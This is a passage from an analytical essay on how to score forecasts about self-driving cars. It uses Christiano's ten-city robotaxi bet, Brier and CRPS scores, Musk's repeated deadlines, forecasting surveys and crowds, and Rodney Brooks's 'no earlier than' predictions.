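According to *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026*, Musk said in 2025 that the "acid test" was whether you can go to sleep in the car and wake up at your destination, and the first question uses that test. The numbers in the fourth question come from the insurers' estimate that human drivers have one injury crash every 660,000 miles. At that rate, people would have about 30 injury crashes in 20 million miles, and the chance of their having 20 or fewer would be less than 5%. So a "yes" would be decent evidence that the taxis are safer than people, at least on the roads where they drive. The test is slightly hard on Tesla, because the human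 figure includes only crashes that police recorded.

In early December 2026, the answer to each of the first three questions is "no". Tesla's taxis, for instance, run in only six metropolitan areas. The fourth can't be answered yet, because the taxis had driven only about 2 million unsupervised miles by October.

The questions still need rules for missing evidence. If Tesla doesn't say whether anyone watches its taxis remotely, question 3 should resolve "no", since the company could easily have answered it. If the taxis drive fewer than 20 million miles, question 4 should be void, because too little driving is not evidence of danger. Someone with no money or reputation at stake should make any other rulings and publish them with the date.

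Tesla's current plan shows why it helps to separate the questions. If owners can add their cars to its taxi fleet in 2027 as planned, Tesla could reasonably announce that customers' cars drive themselves, but the answer to question 1 would still be "no".

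## How wrong is a forecast that comes true late or in part?

A well-worded question is answered yes or no, and a "no" covers everything from a forecast that came true a week late to one that never came true. A forecast by Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, falls in between. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He lost them, and said so publicly in July 2023. By the end of August 2026 the public could ride in driverless taxis in ten US cities.

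### When did the tenth city open?

Christiano's forecast was far from met at its deadline. Waymo then served 180 square miles around Phoenix (Waymo 2023), where anyone could hail a car. The zone included parts of Phoenix, Scottsdale, Tempe, Chandler and Mesa, so even counting each municipality separately gives only five cities. In San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise still had waiting lists, and many of Cruise's riders could use its cars only at night. Christiano thought Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified.

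The date Waymo reached its tenth city depends on what "available" means. On 24 February 2026 Waymo went from six metropolitan areas to ten by adding Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, but Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) explains that the company was inviting selected people from a waiting list. Waymo then dropped the lists one city at a time, starting with Miami and Orlando in April (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo launches public robotaxi service in Miami and Orlando*), followed by Nashville on 25 June, Dallas on 4 August and Houston on 20 August.

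Houston is Waymo's tenth city if Austin and Atlanta count, though Uber handles the bookings in those two cities and may send a human driver instead. If they don't count, Waymo reached its tenth city on 14 October, when it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

| What counts as available | Date of the tenth city | Months late | Share of the original 87 months |
|---|---|---|---|
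| Some members of the public can ride, by invitation | 24 February 2026 | 31 | 36% |
| Anyone can request a ride, through Uber in two of the cities | 20 August 2026 | 37 | 43% |
| Anyone can hail a car that is certain to be driverless | 14 October 2026 | 39 | 45% |

Las Vegas might also count as a city, since Zoox offers free rides between fixed stops there, and so might Dallas and Houston, where Tesla has small fleets. Including them would make the middle date some weeks earlier. The calculations below use 20 August.

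Waymo's own description was looser than any of these. On 8 July 2026 it wrote that anyone could download the app and hail a car in "over 10 cities", but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio still had waiting lists.

Some of Christiano's bets were stricter, requiring the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. He calculated this coverage by multiplying the share of days when the weather lets the cars run by the share of commute endpoints inside the service zone. In 2023 he thought Phoenix would not yet pass, but San Francisco probably would as soon as the service opened there.

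Almost certainly, fewer than ten cities pass today. By April, according to estimates in Electrek (2026), Waymo covered about 60 square miles of San Antonio (roughly 12% of its land) and 50 of Dallas (15%). In September, its zones in Houston and Nashville were about 50 square miles each (roughly 8% and 11%). Jobs cluster in the centre, so the zones must cover a larger share of commutes than of land, but that share seems unlikely to reach half. Waymo has opened 13 cities to everyone, so without these four at most nine can pass. The test is harder to pass if both ends of a commute have to lie in the zone. In that case, if homes and workplaces were spread independently of each other, the zone would need to hold about 71% of each (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

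### Three scores for one bet

The simplest way to score the bet is win or lose, and Christiano lost. That result decided who got paid, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. But this method scores everyone on the same side equally. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought the idea was absurd would both count as winners.

The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, accounts for confidence. An even-odds bet is equivalent to a 50% forecast, which scores 0.5² = 0.25. Someone who claims to know nothing and answers 50% to every question gets the same score. Christiano's actual probability in April 2016 was 60%, which scores 0.36.

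Looking back in 2023, he thought that 30% to 40% would have been a sensible forecast on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier score seems to contradict him, because 10% scores 0.01. The contradiction goes away once we separate the score a forecaster got from the score they should have expected. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who states f can expect to score

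p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a bad forecast. If the true chance was 35%, forecasts of 60% and 10% both receive an extra penalty of 0.0625, so Christiano's claim is exactly right, though he is judging his own forecasting. A sceptic who thinks the true chance was 10% would say that the 60% forecast received an extra penalty of 0.25 and the 10% forecast received none. One outcome can't settle which of them is right, and a dozen bets on nearly the same question add little evidence.

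The third score is lateness, which is the delay divided by the forecast's horizon, because distant dates are harder to predict than near ones. The tenth city came 37 months after the deadline, on a forecast made 87 months ahead, so it took 43% longer than Christiano had bet it would. This score also shows how much smaller his miss was than the carmakers'. Musk's December 2015 forecast of complete autonomy in about two years is now nine years overdue, or four and a half times its horizon.

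A missed forecast can look much less wrong when measured by how late it came true than by how far short it was on the due date, because fast growth closes a large shortfall in a short time. In July 2023, Christiano had one of the ten cities he had forecast, so he was 90% short, but he turned out to be only 43% late.

When a quantity grows more slowly, a modest shortfall can mean a long delay. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in the *Ready to Ride* announcement that the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. The national total in September was probably about 630,000 a week, if cars elsewhere were as busy as the ones in California, which is 37% short of a million. If rides keep growing by 50% a year, as they did in California, Waymo will reach a million in about November 2027. That would be nearly a year late on a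 forecast made ten months ahead, a delay of more than 100% of the forecast period. Reporting only the shortfall or only the delay can therefore make the same miss look mild or severe.

### Scoring a whole range of dates

"By July 2023" is a single cut in time, and a forecaster usually believes more than that. They might think 2020 very unlikely, 2025 fairly likely and 2040 almost certain. The continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use for quantities such as temperature, can mark the whole set of beliefs at once:

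CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt.

Here F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by date t, and H(t) is 0 before it happens and 1 afterwards. The formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "has it happened yet?" over all dates. The result is in years, and lower is better.

If the forecaster names one date with complete certainty, F jumps from 0 to 1 on that date. F and H then differ by 1 between the forecast date and the actual date and are equal everywhere else, so the score is the number of years between the two dates.

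Christiano stated only one point on his curve in 2016, so nobody can calculate this score for him. The table shows what imaginary forecasters would have scored for the tenth city, with 20 August 2026 as the true date. "Spread evenly" means the forecaster considered every date in the period equally likely.

| Forecast made in 2016 | Chance given to "by mid-2023" | CRPS, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly mid-2020 | 100% | 6.1 |
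| Exactly mid-2030 | 0% | 3.9 |
| Exactly mid-2023 | 100% | 3.1 |
| Spread evenly from mid-2021 to mid-2025 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Spread evenly from mid-2017 to mid-2029 | 50% | 1.8 |

Both of the spread-out forecasters would have called Christiano's bet a coin flip, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on it. But the one who admitted to more uncertainty does better, because the narrower forecast gave 2026 no chance. The person who said 2030 would have won Christiano's bet, yet was further from the truth than the person who said 2023 and lost it. A bet with a deadline depends only on which side of the deadline a forecast falls, not on how far the forecast is from the actual date.

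The score also works for forecasts that haven't come true yet. A person who named the end of 2017 for a car that drives itself everywhere has a score of nine years so far, and it rises by one every year. The score is stricter about "never". Someone who held until the end that robotaxis would never reach ten cities has F = 0 throughout, so their score rises by one every year after August 2026, without limit. In practice a scorer has to choose an end date, and should choose it before knowing who benefits.

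### Wrong twice for being late

Weather forecasters ran into a version of this problem when their computer models became detailed enough to place individual storms. Suppose a model forecasts a thunderstorm over a town at 3 pm and it arrives at 5 pm. Checked hour by hour, the forecast is wrong twice, with a false alarm at 3 pm and a missed storm at 5 pm. A forecast of a dry day is wrong only at 5 pm. The first forecast is more useful to someone planning a picnic, but it scores worse. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it favors vague models over detailed ones.

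When people check technology forecasts year by year, they count one that comes true late as wrong twice. Someone who said in 2016 that the tenth city would open in 2023 was wrong in 2023, when critics wrote articles about the failure, and wrong again in 2026, when it opened in a year they hadn't forecast. Someone who never expected it to open was wrong only in 2026, when few people were still checking.

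When meteorologists verify forecasts, they usually allow for near misses by setting a tolerance window. A forecast storm counts as a hit if a real one occurs within, say, two hours or 50 kilometres of it. They often try several window sizes and report the smallest at which the forecast becomes useful.

A forecast of mid-2023 for the tenth city is a miss if we allow an error of two years either way, but a hit if we allow four. Allowing four years also makes the sceptic's forecast of mid-2030 a hit, since it was 3.9 years out. A window wide enough to count an optimist's forecast as a hit will usually do the same for some pessimists' forecasts, so applying it to only one side biases the judgement.

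How much error in timing to allow depends on what people were going to do with the forecast. If a rain forecast is off by two hours, it hardly matters to a farmer who wants rain, but it matters a great deal to a pilot about to land. Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, hoped that his son would never need a driving licence. A delay of even three years would make the forecast wrong for that purpose, but would hardly matter to a city planning a road to last fifty years.

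### Close to the truth, but by whose count?

If a forecast gives a date, we can easily measure how late it came true. There is no such obvious measure for a forecast that comes true in part, such as one that gets the technology right and the customers wrong. We would need to measure what philosophers call truthlikeness, which is how near a false claim is to the truth. Philosophers of science have long worried about this problem. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is strictly speaking false, but it is surely nearer the truth than the theories it replaced.

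In the 1960s Karl Popper proposed that, roughly, one theory is nearer the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no additional false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed independently that, by this definition, no false theory is ever nearer the truth than another, which defeats the definition's purpose. Tichý suggested instead listing the basic facts and counting how many each theory gets wrong.

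For cars, we can ask three yes-or-no questions about the end of 2026: whether cities have driverless taxis, whether private cars can drive themselves unsupervised from door to door, and whether people can take driverless trips across the country. We can then compare a sceptic, who said none of this would happen, with a carmaker, who predicted private cars that would drive themselves across the country but did not consider taxis.

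| | Taxis in cities | Private cars | Trips across the country | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | No | |
| Sceptic | No | No | No | 1 |
| Carmaker | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

On this count, the sceptic wins easily. But Miller pointed out that such counts depend on how you divide the world into facts. Someone more interested in whether self-driving would arrive everywhere at once or reach some uses before others might ask whether there are self-driving taxis, and whether private cars and cross-country trips each have the same status as taxis.

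| | Taxis in cities | Private cars same as taxis | Trips across the country same as taxis | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | No | |
| Sceptic | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Carmaker | No | No | No | 1 |

Now the carmaker is nearer the truth, though neither the forecasts nor the facts have changed. The two lists of questions contain the same information, since you can work out the answers to either list from the answers to the other.

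One reply is that the first list is more natural, and that a carmaker who expected cars to work and taxis not to deserves little credit for predicting that the two would differ. That seems right in this case, but many real disputes have no natural list. Tesla's supporters tend to divide the subject by where the car can drive, which favors Tesla, while Waymo's supporters tend to divide it by whether anyone has to supervise the car. A sensible solution is to choose the parts before the results come in, based on what someone will use the forecast for. A family deciding whether to buy a car and a taxi driver deciding whether to retrain need different lists, and the same forecast may have been nearly right for one of them and useless to the other.

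### "Next year", ten times

A single forecast that comes true three years late differs from one that somebody renews every year. Suppose someone says "next year" ten years in a row, is 50% confident each time, and is wrong each time. If the ten forecasts were independent, the chance of this would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Musk has rarely attached a probability to the dates he has given since 2015, but he has usually sounded more than 50% confident. At 80% confidence, under the same assumption, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in ten million.

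These forecasts are not independent, though. Whatever kept a car from being ready one year, perhaps a flaw in the whole approach or a long list of rare situations nobody had thought of, is usually still there the next year. One misjudgment about how hard the problem is can make all ten wrong.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the forecaster starts out 90% sure that the problem is nearly solved, with a 50% chance of being solved each year, and gives a 10% chance that it is hard, with a 5% chance of being solved each year. The probability of ten misses in a row is then about 6%, about sixty times the coin-flip figure. Such a run is unlucky, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster was foolish at the start.

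The same model shows what the forecaster should have said later on.

| Misses so far | Probability that the problem is nearly solved | Probability that it arrives next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 46% |
| 3 | 57% | 31% |
| 5 | 27% | 17% |
| 10 | 1% | 6% |

So the common cause excuses the misses, but the forecaster should still have become less confident. Each miss is evidence that the problem is hard, and the confidence of someone who takes this into account will fall to about one in six after five misses. If a forecaster says they took the earlier misses into account and were still at 50% every time, the one-in-a-thousand figure applies again, because probabilities that already allow for the past can be multiplied together. The model's starting numbers are invented, but less optimistic ones would bring the confidence down sooner.

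A forecaster can keep moving a date back without having made a mistake. If something really has a 50% chance of happening each year, like the decay of an atom with a half-life of a year, the honest forecast is the same every January until it happens. A long run of misses with no loss of confidence is the sign of a bad forecaster.

Christiano, by contrast, put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. After losing in July 2023, he gave a new median of two and a half years for driverless taxis in ten of the fifty largest US cities, and three and a half years for the version that covers half of commutes. He had first posted two years and two and a half years, but he changed both figures within a minute and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable they were.

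The first of these new dates was January 2026. Orlando isn't among the fifty largest cities, so if each metropolitan area counts once, service in the tenth qualifying city opened to everyone on 14 October 2026, nine months late on a thirty-month forecast. That delay is 30% of the forecast period, somewhat better than the 43% for the 2016 forecast, even though Cruise, which was expanding into several cities when he wrote, stopped its driverless rides three months later. He will almost certainly miss the second date, January 2027.

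Repeating a forecast until it comes true also lowers its average error. If someone predicts a self-driving car "next year" ten years in a row and only the last forecast is right, the first was off by nine years, the second by eight, and so on down to zero. The average error is four and a half years, half that of someone who made only the first forecast, and the forecaster can point to the last one as a success. But a listener who heard "next year" every year learned nothing about which year it would be.

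### The usual defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, then asked the experts who had been wrong to explain themselves. They kept giving the same few arguments: the conditions for the forecast had not been met, an outside shock had intervened, it had almost happened, only the timing was off, the outcome was a fluke, politics is too unpredictable for anyone, or it had been the right mistake to make. Tetlock didn't think these were always bad arguments, but he was suspicious because experts hardly ever applied them to their own successes, for example by volunteering that they had almost been wrong.

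#### Only the timing was off

The ten-city forecast was wrong only in its timing, and the scores above give that its proper weight. This is a much weaker defence for a forecast that was only about the date. Few of the people who bet against Christiano can have thought that driverless taxis would never come, so the taxis' eventual arrival doesn't refute them. The defence also can't be used until the technology arrives. Nobody can yet say that forecasts of a private car that lets its owner sleep on the way to any destination were wrong only in their timing, because no such car has arrived and the size of the error is still unknown.

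#### Regulators blocked it

According to this defence, the technology would have been ready but officials stood in the way, so the forecast should be read as conditional on their approval. Musk often stated this condition, as he did in his 2020 forecast of robotaxis. If the condition isn't met, the forecast is void rather than right. But the condition held in some states, so the forecast can be checked there.

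Texas allowed driverless cars on its roads without a state permit from September 2017 until May 2026, when it began requiring authorisation. Florida dropped its requirement for a human driver in 2019. If permits had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have appeared in Texas in about 2018 and stayed there while companies waited for California. Instead, Waymo first opened to the public in Arizona, in 2020, and Cruise opened in San Francisco, where it needed several permits, months before it opened in Austin, where it needed none. Tesla's taxis started in Austin in 2025 with a monitor on board, although Texas law did not require one. Hudson Labs likewise concludes about the 2020 forecast that approval was not the only thing missing, because the software still needed a person to supervise it.

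Christiano could not have used this defence either. Four of Waymo's cities are in Texas and three are in Florida. With Phoenix, that makes eight, so a company with the technology in 2020 could have come close to ten without California's approval.

Regulators caused some of the delay. In the summer of 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission postponed its vote on letting Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, which pushed a second city past Christiano's deadline. In February 2026 Waymo expanded in Texas just after what Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) describes as a setback in New York. Federal safety standards, which assume that a car has a steering wheel, were also an obstacle for vehicles like the one Ford had announced. These obstacles can explain why a particular city or vehicle was late, but not why nobody had a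 service in Dallas.

#### An outside shock

The pandemic is the obvious excuse for the delay. Christiano thought it had been a major setback for ride services, but he didn't claim bad luck. He guessed that the world had turned out about as one should have expected. The dates support his guess. Waymo suspended its rides in Phoenix in March 2020 and opened them to the public that October, so it directly lost about seven months. Even if the indirect effects on money and hiring had delayed the industry by two full years, without the pandemic the tenth city would have opened in August 2024 instead of August 2026, still a year after the deadline.

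More generally, a probability of 60% is supposed to leave room for shocks, because over seven years something is bound to go wrong, even if nobody can say what. Shocks can also help. The AI boom since 2022 brought money, chips and better methods to every company working on self-driving, and no forecaster has asked to be marked down because of it.

#### It nearly happened

Some forecasts nearly come true. Tesla's deliveries in 2020 fell 451 cars short of Musk's forecast, and it is pedantic to call that a failure of judgment. A miss is narrow if little would have had to be different for the forecast to come true. For Christiano's bet to succeed, companies would have had to open in nine more cities before July 2023, each with its own depots and months of testing. No single event just before the deadline could have produced all nine. The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service came three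 months after the deadline, so it can't explain the miss.

For self-driving cars, the defence that a forecast was nearly right is most misleading when it relies on a good demonstration. Such a demonstration often feels like a near miss, but a car that finishes 99% of its trips may still need to become a hundred or a thousand times more reliable.

#### Overpromising was useful

According to this argument, which is close to Tetlock's "right mistake", bold dates attracted money and engineers, and without them there would be no robotaxis. This may be true, since investors don't usually fund ten years of research on a promise of "probably by 2030", but the evidence is mixed. Tesla promised more than most and runs robotaxis today, but Ford dropped its bold date within a year and General Motors gave up on Cruise. Waymo's founders also overpromised, but Waymo kept going for a decade on Google's money,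 which didn't depend on the public believing in a date.

Even if the argument is right that making the claim had good results, that is a reason to forgive the person who made it, not to think the claim was close to the truth. Christiano had a better version of the argument. He wanted to stake out a position and get as many people as possible to bet against it, so he accepted even odds when he could have asked for better ones. His forecast was useful because it was easy to check, and he bore the loss himself when it turned out to be wrong.

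## Who forecast better: surveyed experts, crowds, bettors or sceptics?

Christiano's forecast is easy to score because he named a number of cities, a date and a stake. Most other forecasters outside the industry gave much less detail. Some answered one survey question, some entered a probability on a forecasting site, and some wrote a date in a blog post. They also answered different questions, so a good score may only mean that the question was easy.

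### A conference in 2014

In July 2014, 217 of the roughly 560 people at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco said when they expected various kinds of self-driving to reach the US market. Steven Underwood had already put the questions to a panel of 20 experts, most of them from the car industry, as he explains in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The table gives each group's median years and omits a question about truck convoys.

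| System | Panel | Symposium | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle for campuses and pedestrian areas | 2016 | 2018 | Partly met, with safety drivers on board |
| Freeway driving from entrance to exit, with the driver taking over when needed | 2018 | 2019 | Missed. Mercedes-Benz's 2023 feature works only in slow traffic |
| The same, but the car gets itself to safety if the driver doesn't respond | 2019 | 2020 | Missed |
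| Whole trips on freeways and streets, with the person in the driver's seat free to do other things | 2025 | 2025 | Missed in private cars |
| Whole trips on any road with nobody on board, as in a robotaxi | 2030 | 2030 | Not due. Robotaxis have done this in limited areas since 2020 |

Only the forecast date for shuttles came close to being right. *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, lists free rides with a safety driver on set routes in two Texas cities in 2018.

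Most respondents, not just the median one, expected automated freeway driving too early. Three quarters of the panel expected a car that could get itself to safety to arrive by 2022, and three quarters of the symposium attendees expected it by 2024. No carmaker sells one in late 2026. The symposium's 217 answers are weaker support for the panel than they look, because Underwood showed the attendees the panel's results before they answered. Their medians were the same as the panel's or one to two years later.

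The panel had become more confident over successive rounds. Across all the systems, panellists answered "never" nine times in the first round and once in the third. Arguments may have persuaded some of the holdouts, but others may have moved towards the group, since the Delphi method aims for agreement.

Both groups also got the order wrong. After the shuttles, they expected freeway driving in private cars next and driverless taxis last, more than ten years later, but the taxis came first. The questionnaire included no question about taxis confined to part of a city, so respondents had no chance to forecast the service Waymo opened six years later.

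### Nearly 19,000 members of the public

*When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019) reports 15 online surveys, run between June 2014 and January 2019, that asked people this question about their own country. The median of the 18,970 answers, which came from 128 countries, was 2030.

The 2030 forecast is already wrong for the United States. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year. If every one sold from January 2027 could drive itself anywhere, about 64 million of the country's nearly 300 million vehicles could do so by the end of 2030, little more than a fifth. Few countries replace their cars fast enough to get a different result. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, came out in 1995 and took 20 years to reach most cars on American roads.

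In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, between 15% and 22% of people answered 2020. In 2018 only 3% to 5% did. Part of this drop came from 2020 getting closer, since by 2018 it was obvious that most cars would not be driving themselves in two years. The median answer stayed between 2030 and 2035 throughout. The 5,237 people who gave a year in more than one survey showed little learning, as 39% moved to a later year and 35% to an earlier one.

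People who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier years than people who hadn't. But the median answer from 38 students and staff at the researchers' own technical university in Delft was 2040, compared with 2028 for the 113 Dutch people in the online surveys. The Delft group was small and young, so this is only weak evidence that people became more optimistic from reading about self-driving cars and less optimistic from studying engineering.

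### Dates that move as the years pass

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry every two years since 2021. Its *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that by 2023 the dates they expected had slipped by two to three years on average. The industry was therefore no closer to its own target than in 2021, and perhaps further away.

McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that the dates had slipped by another one to two years by the 2025 survey. The date for large-scale robotaxis moved from 2029 to 2030, which cut the expected wait from six years to five, though McKinsey's 2023 write-up had already given 2030. The date for trials of private cars that drive themselves in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, so they were still seven years away, as they had been in 2023. None of these dates has passed. But a forecaster who noticed the pattern in 2023 could have matched the 2025 answers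 for private cars by adding a couple of years to each date.

Researchers outside the companies were somewhat more cautious. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed 67 published timelines for the United States and the world, along with a sample of company announcements. The median forecast among researchers was that automated cars would be available in 6 years. The companies' median was 4.5 years for private cars and 3.5 for taxis and deliveries. The company sample came from press coverage and wasn't exhaustive, so it probably leans towards bold claims.

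The review's main finding is that no forecast timeline for mass deployment had been met by September 2022, but hardly any of the forecasts were due by then. Of the 26 forecasts of market share, only three covered any year up to 2022, and each of those gave a range running to 2035 or later. One of the three, from 1991 and co-written by Underwood, predicted that most vehicles would be highly automated at some point between 2011 and 2035.

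The forecasts for 2030 will be a harder test. In most of the review's forecasts, 10% to 25% of all vehicles are automated by then. In the United States, that would be at least 30 million vehicles, and Waymo has about 4,500.

Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe*, reviewed 28 sources and found that studies published before 2019 were more optimistic about Levels 4 and 5 than later ones. They also interviewed seven experts in 2023, five of whom thought that Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050. In 2014, half of Underwood's panel had expected full automation by 2030. The shift is very large, though seven interviewees are too few to measure it precisely, and they were talking mostly about Europe.

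### Crowds that gave probabilities

Survey answers are dates, so it is hard to tell how sure the respondents were. Forecasting sites ask for probabilities instead. On the last day of 2015, just after Musk had said that complete autonomy was about two years away, zavaindar (2015) asked Metaculus users about roughly the same claim in *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* The 198 forecasters gave it a 35% probability, and the question resolved "no".

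The crowd's 35% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.35² = 0.12, better than the 0.25 for a coin flip. The crowd correctly thought that Musk was probably wrong, but 35% was still far too high for a car that does not exist nine years later. A 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025.

Metaculus forecasters stayed optimistic for years. *In what year will half of new cars sold in the US* (2017) asked when half of new cars would be fully autonomous. When the question closed to new forecasts on 1 January 2020, the median was December 2031, with a one-in-four chance by December 2027. By November 2025, the site's median date for Level 5 cars becoming available was August 2029. Together, the two medians leave only 28 months for these cars to go from first availability to half of new sales, which takes decades for most car technology. Metaculus users must have expected the first cars much sooner in 2020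 than they did in 2025, unless they took "fully autonomous" to mean something easier than Level 5.

*Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes a forecasting tournament that ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew nearly 1,600 people. Eight of its 17 questions were about self-driving cars. The crowd started out optimistic on six of those eight and later turned pessimistic on five of the six.

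The table compares the crowd's early probabilities on four yes-or-no questions with those of a forecaster who always predicts no change and so gives every event a probability of zero.

| Question | Crowd's early probability | Outcome | Crowd's Brier score | Score for "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle with Waymo, or lose, over stolen trade secrets? | 75% | Yes | 0.06 | 1 |
| Will the president sign a law exempting more self-driving cars from safety standards? | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0 |
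| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public? | 75% | Yes | 0.06 | 1 |
| Will General Motors test a self-driving car in New York City? | 70% | No | 0.49 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The crowd wins clearly, but the result depends on how the Waymo question was resolved. Its terms counted Waymo's "early rider" programme as open to the public, and it resolved "yes" in March 2018. A year later, Waymo's trial in Phoenix was still limited to 400 pre-approved people. Reeves and Polymarket later applied a rule to Tesla that excluded hand-picked riders. Under that rule, the Waymo question would have resolved "no", and the crowd's average would be 0.30, compared with 0.25 for "no change".

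The crowd also became less accurate on that question, as its probability fell from 75% in November 2017 to 15% by the time the question resolved, for a Brier score of 0.72. Kapoor and colleagues count it as one of only two questions out of 17 on which the consensus stayed wrong to the end. They attribute the pessimism to uncertainty, legal liability and public mistrust, and note that nearly everyone was more than 80% sure of one answer or the other. The 15% was therefore mostly an average of two confident groups rather than a considered view that many people shared.

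On most of the other questions, the crowd gradually moved to the right answer as the deadline approached. This is useful for someone who needs to know what will happen next month, but it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts made years ahead are.

Bettors have left even less evidence. Polymarket's 14% forecast for a driverless Tesla service by the end of June 2025 scores well, at 0.02, but it came within weeks of the deadline, when reporters could see what Tesla was doing in Austin. The long-range bets, such as Christiano's, were private deals at even odds. The people who bet against him won, but they never had to state a probability, so nobody can check their calibration.

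### "No earlier than"

Brooks has the best-documented record of any sceptic because of his yearly scorecards. Almost all of his 2018 predictions say "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows how the ones about self-driving cars scored as of December 2026.

| What would happen | No earlier than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for cars in driverless mode | 2021 | Held |
| Such a lane where the cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | 2024 | Held |
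| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Held, if the Phoenix suburbs that Waymo opened in October 2020 are not a major city |
| Such a service in ten major cities, with cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Held |
| A driverless taxi service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Holding, with Waymo in about 14 |
| A taxi service in a major city with free choice of pick-up point, within a limited area | 2032 | Broken by 2024, unless remote help disqualifies it |
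| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | 2035 | Not due |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, but by 2031 | Not due |

Brooks left the verdict blank for two others, on package delivery vehicles and self-parking garages, both due no earlier than 2023.

This record is less impressive than it looks, because a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right when the event is a long way off. It holds whether the event comes a day after the date, fifty years after, or never. If Brooks had written "2019" on every line, his score so far would be perfect, but his predictions would have been uninformative. Predictions with later dates are riskier. If something has a 5% chance of happening each year, a prediction that it won't happen for three years holds 86% of the time, while a prediction that it won't happen for 14 years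 holds only 49% of the time.

Brooks sometimes judges his own dates as estimates rather than as limits. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. They made up less than 8.5% of sales in the first nine months of 2025, so the prediction will almost certainly hold, yet he calls himself "way too optimistic" about it. If his dates are estimates, the first driverless-only lane is already more than five years late, and the service in ten cities using people's own cars is late too, since he now doubts that it will come before 2050. He can be right if the dates are limits, but a reader counting his successes has to use the same reading for every prediction.

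Of the predictions whose events have happened, Brooks's forecast of a robotaxi service no earlier than 2032 was the riskiest. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He objected that there were humans in the loop, and that regular riders know it is fussier than a human driver about where it stops. The first objection is serious if "driverless" means that no human helps, but he has since loosened his own definition. By the looser one, the service took at most seven years to arrive, when he had allowed at least fourteen. Christiano, the optimist, lost his bets on robotaxis but was closer than Brooks, since reaching ten cities took 43% longer than he had bet it would.

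Brooks's more recent forecasts were mixed. In January 2026 he wrote, correctly, that Waymo had a good shot at opening in the five cities it had promised for the year. He also wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, and that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". By that autumn Tesla was carrying passengers with no monitor on board in several cities, and its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, were in driverless service. The "years away" forecast was therefore wrong, though the service is still small and whether it counts as "real" is debatable.

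### Other people who said "not yet"

Steven Shladover, a pioneer of American research on automated driving, gave the most famous late date. In 2016 he said that vehicles able to drive in every situation "will not be here until 2075", as Bazilinskyy and colleagues quote him, and added that it could happen sooner, "but not by much". Two years earlier he had helped write the symposium questionnaire, on which the median answer for full automation was 2030. His forecast can't be proved right for another 49 years, and "not by much" leaves it unclear how early the cars would have to arrive to prove it wrong.

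Todd Litman, a Canadian transport analyst, bases his forecasts partly on how slowly people replace their cars. In 2018 he expected 40% of vehicles to be fully automated by 2040, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues. In 2023 he expected automated vehicles to become available between 2030 and 2040, at a high price, and to spread widely only after 2045, according to Duboz and colleagues. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because cars that go on sale in the 2030s can't make up 40% of the fleet by 2040. So the dates of a leading sceptic also slipped, by perhaps ten years between 2018 and 2023, although nothing he forecast is due yet. If taxis count, his 2023 date for first availability was already too late when he wrote it, because Waymo was selling driverless rides.

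Some of the scepticism came from inside the industry. In 2018 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said that no car would ever be able to drive in all conditions without sometimes needing a human. That has held so far. Agrawal and colleagues also list a 2022 forecast from Zoox that the technology needed for deployment was 20 to 30 years away. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas three years later, though a free service between fixed stops may be less than the forecast meant by deployment.

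### Who gets remembered

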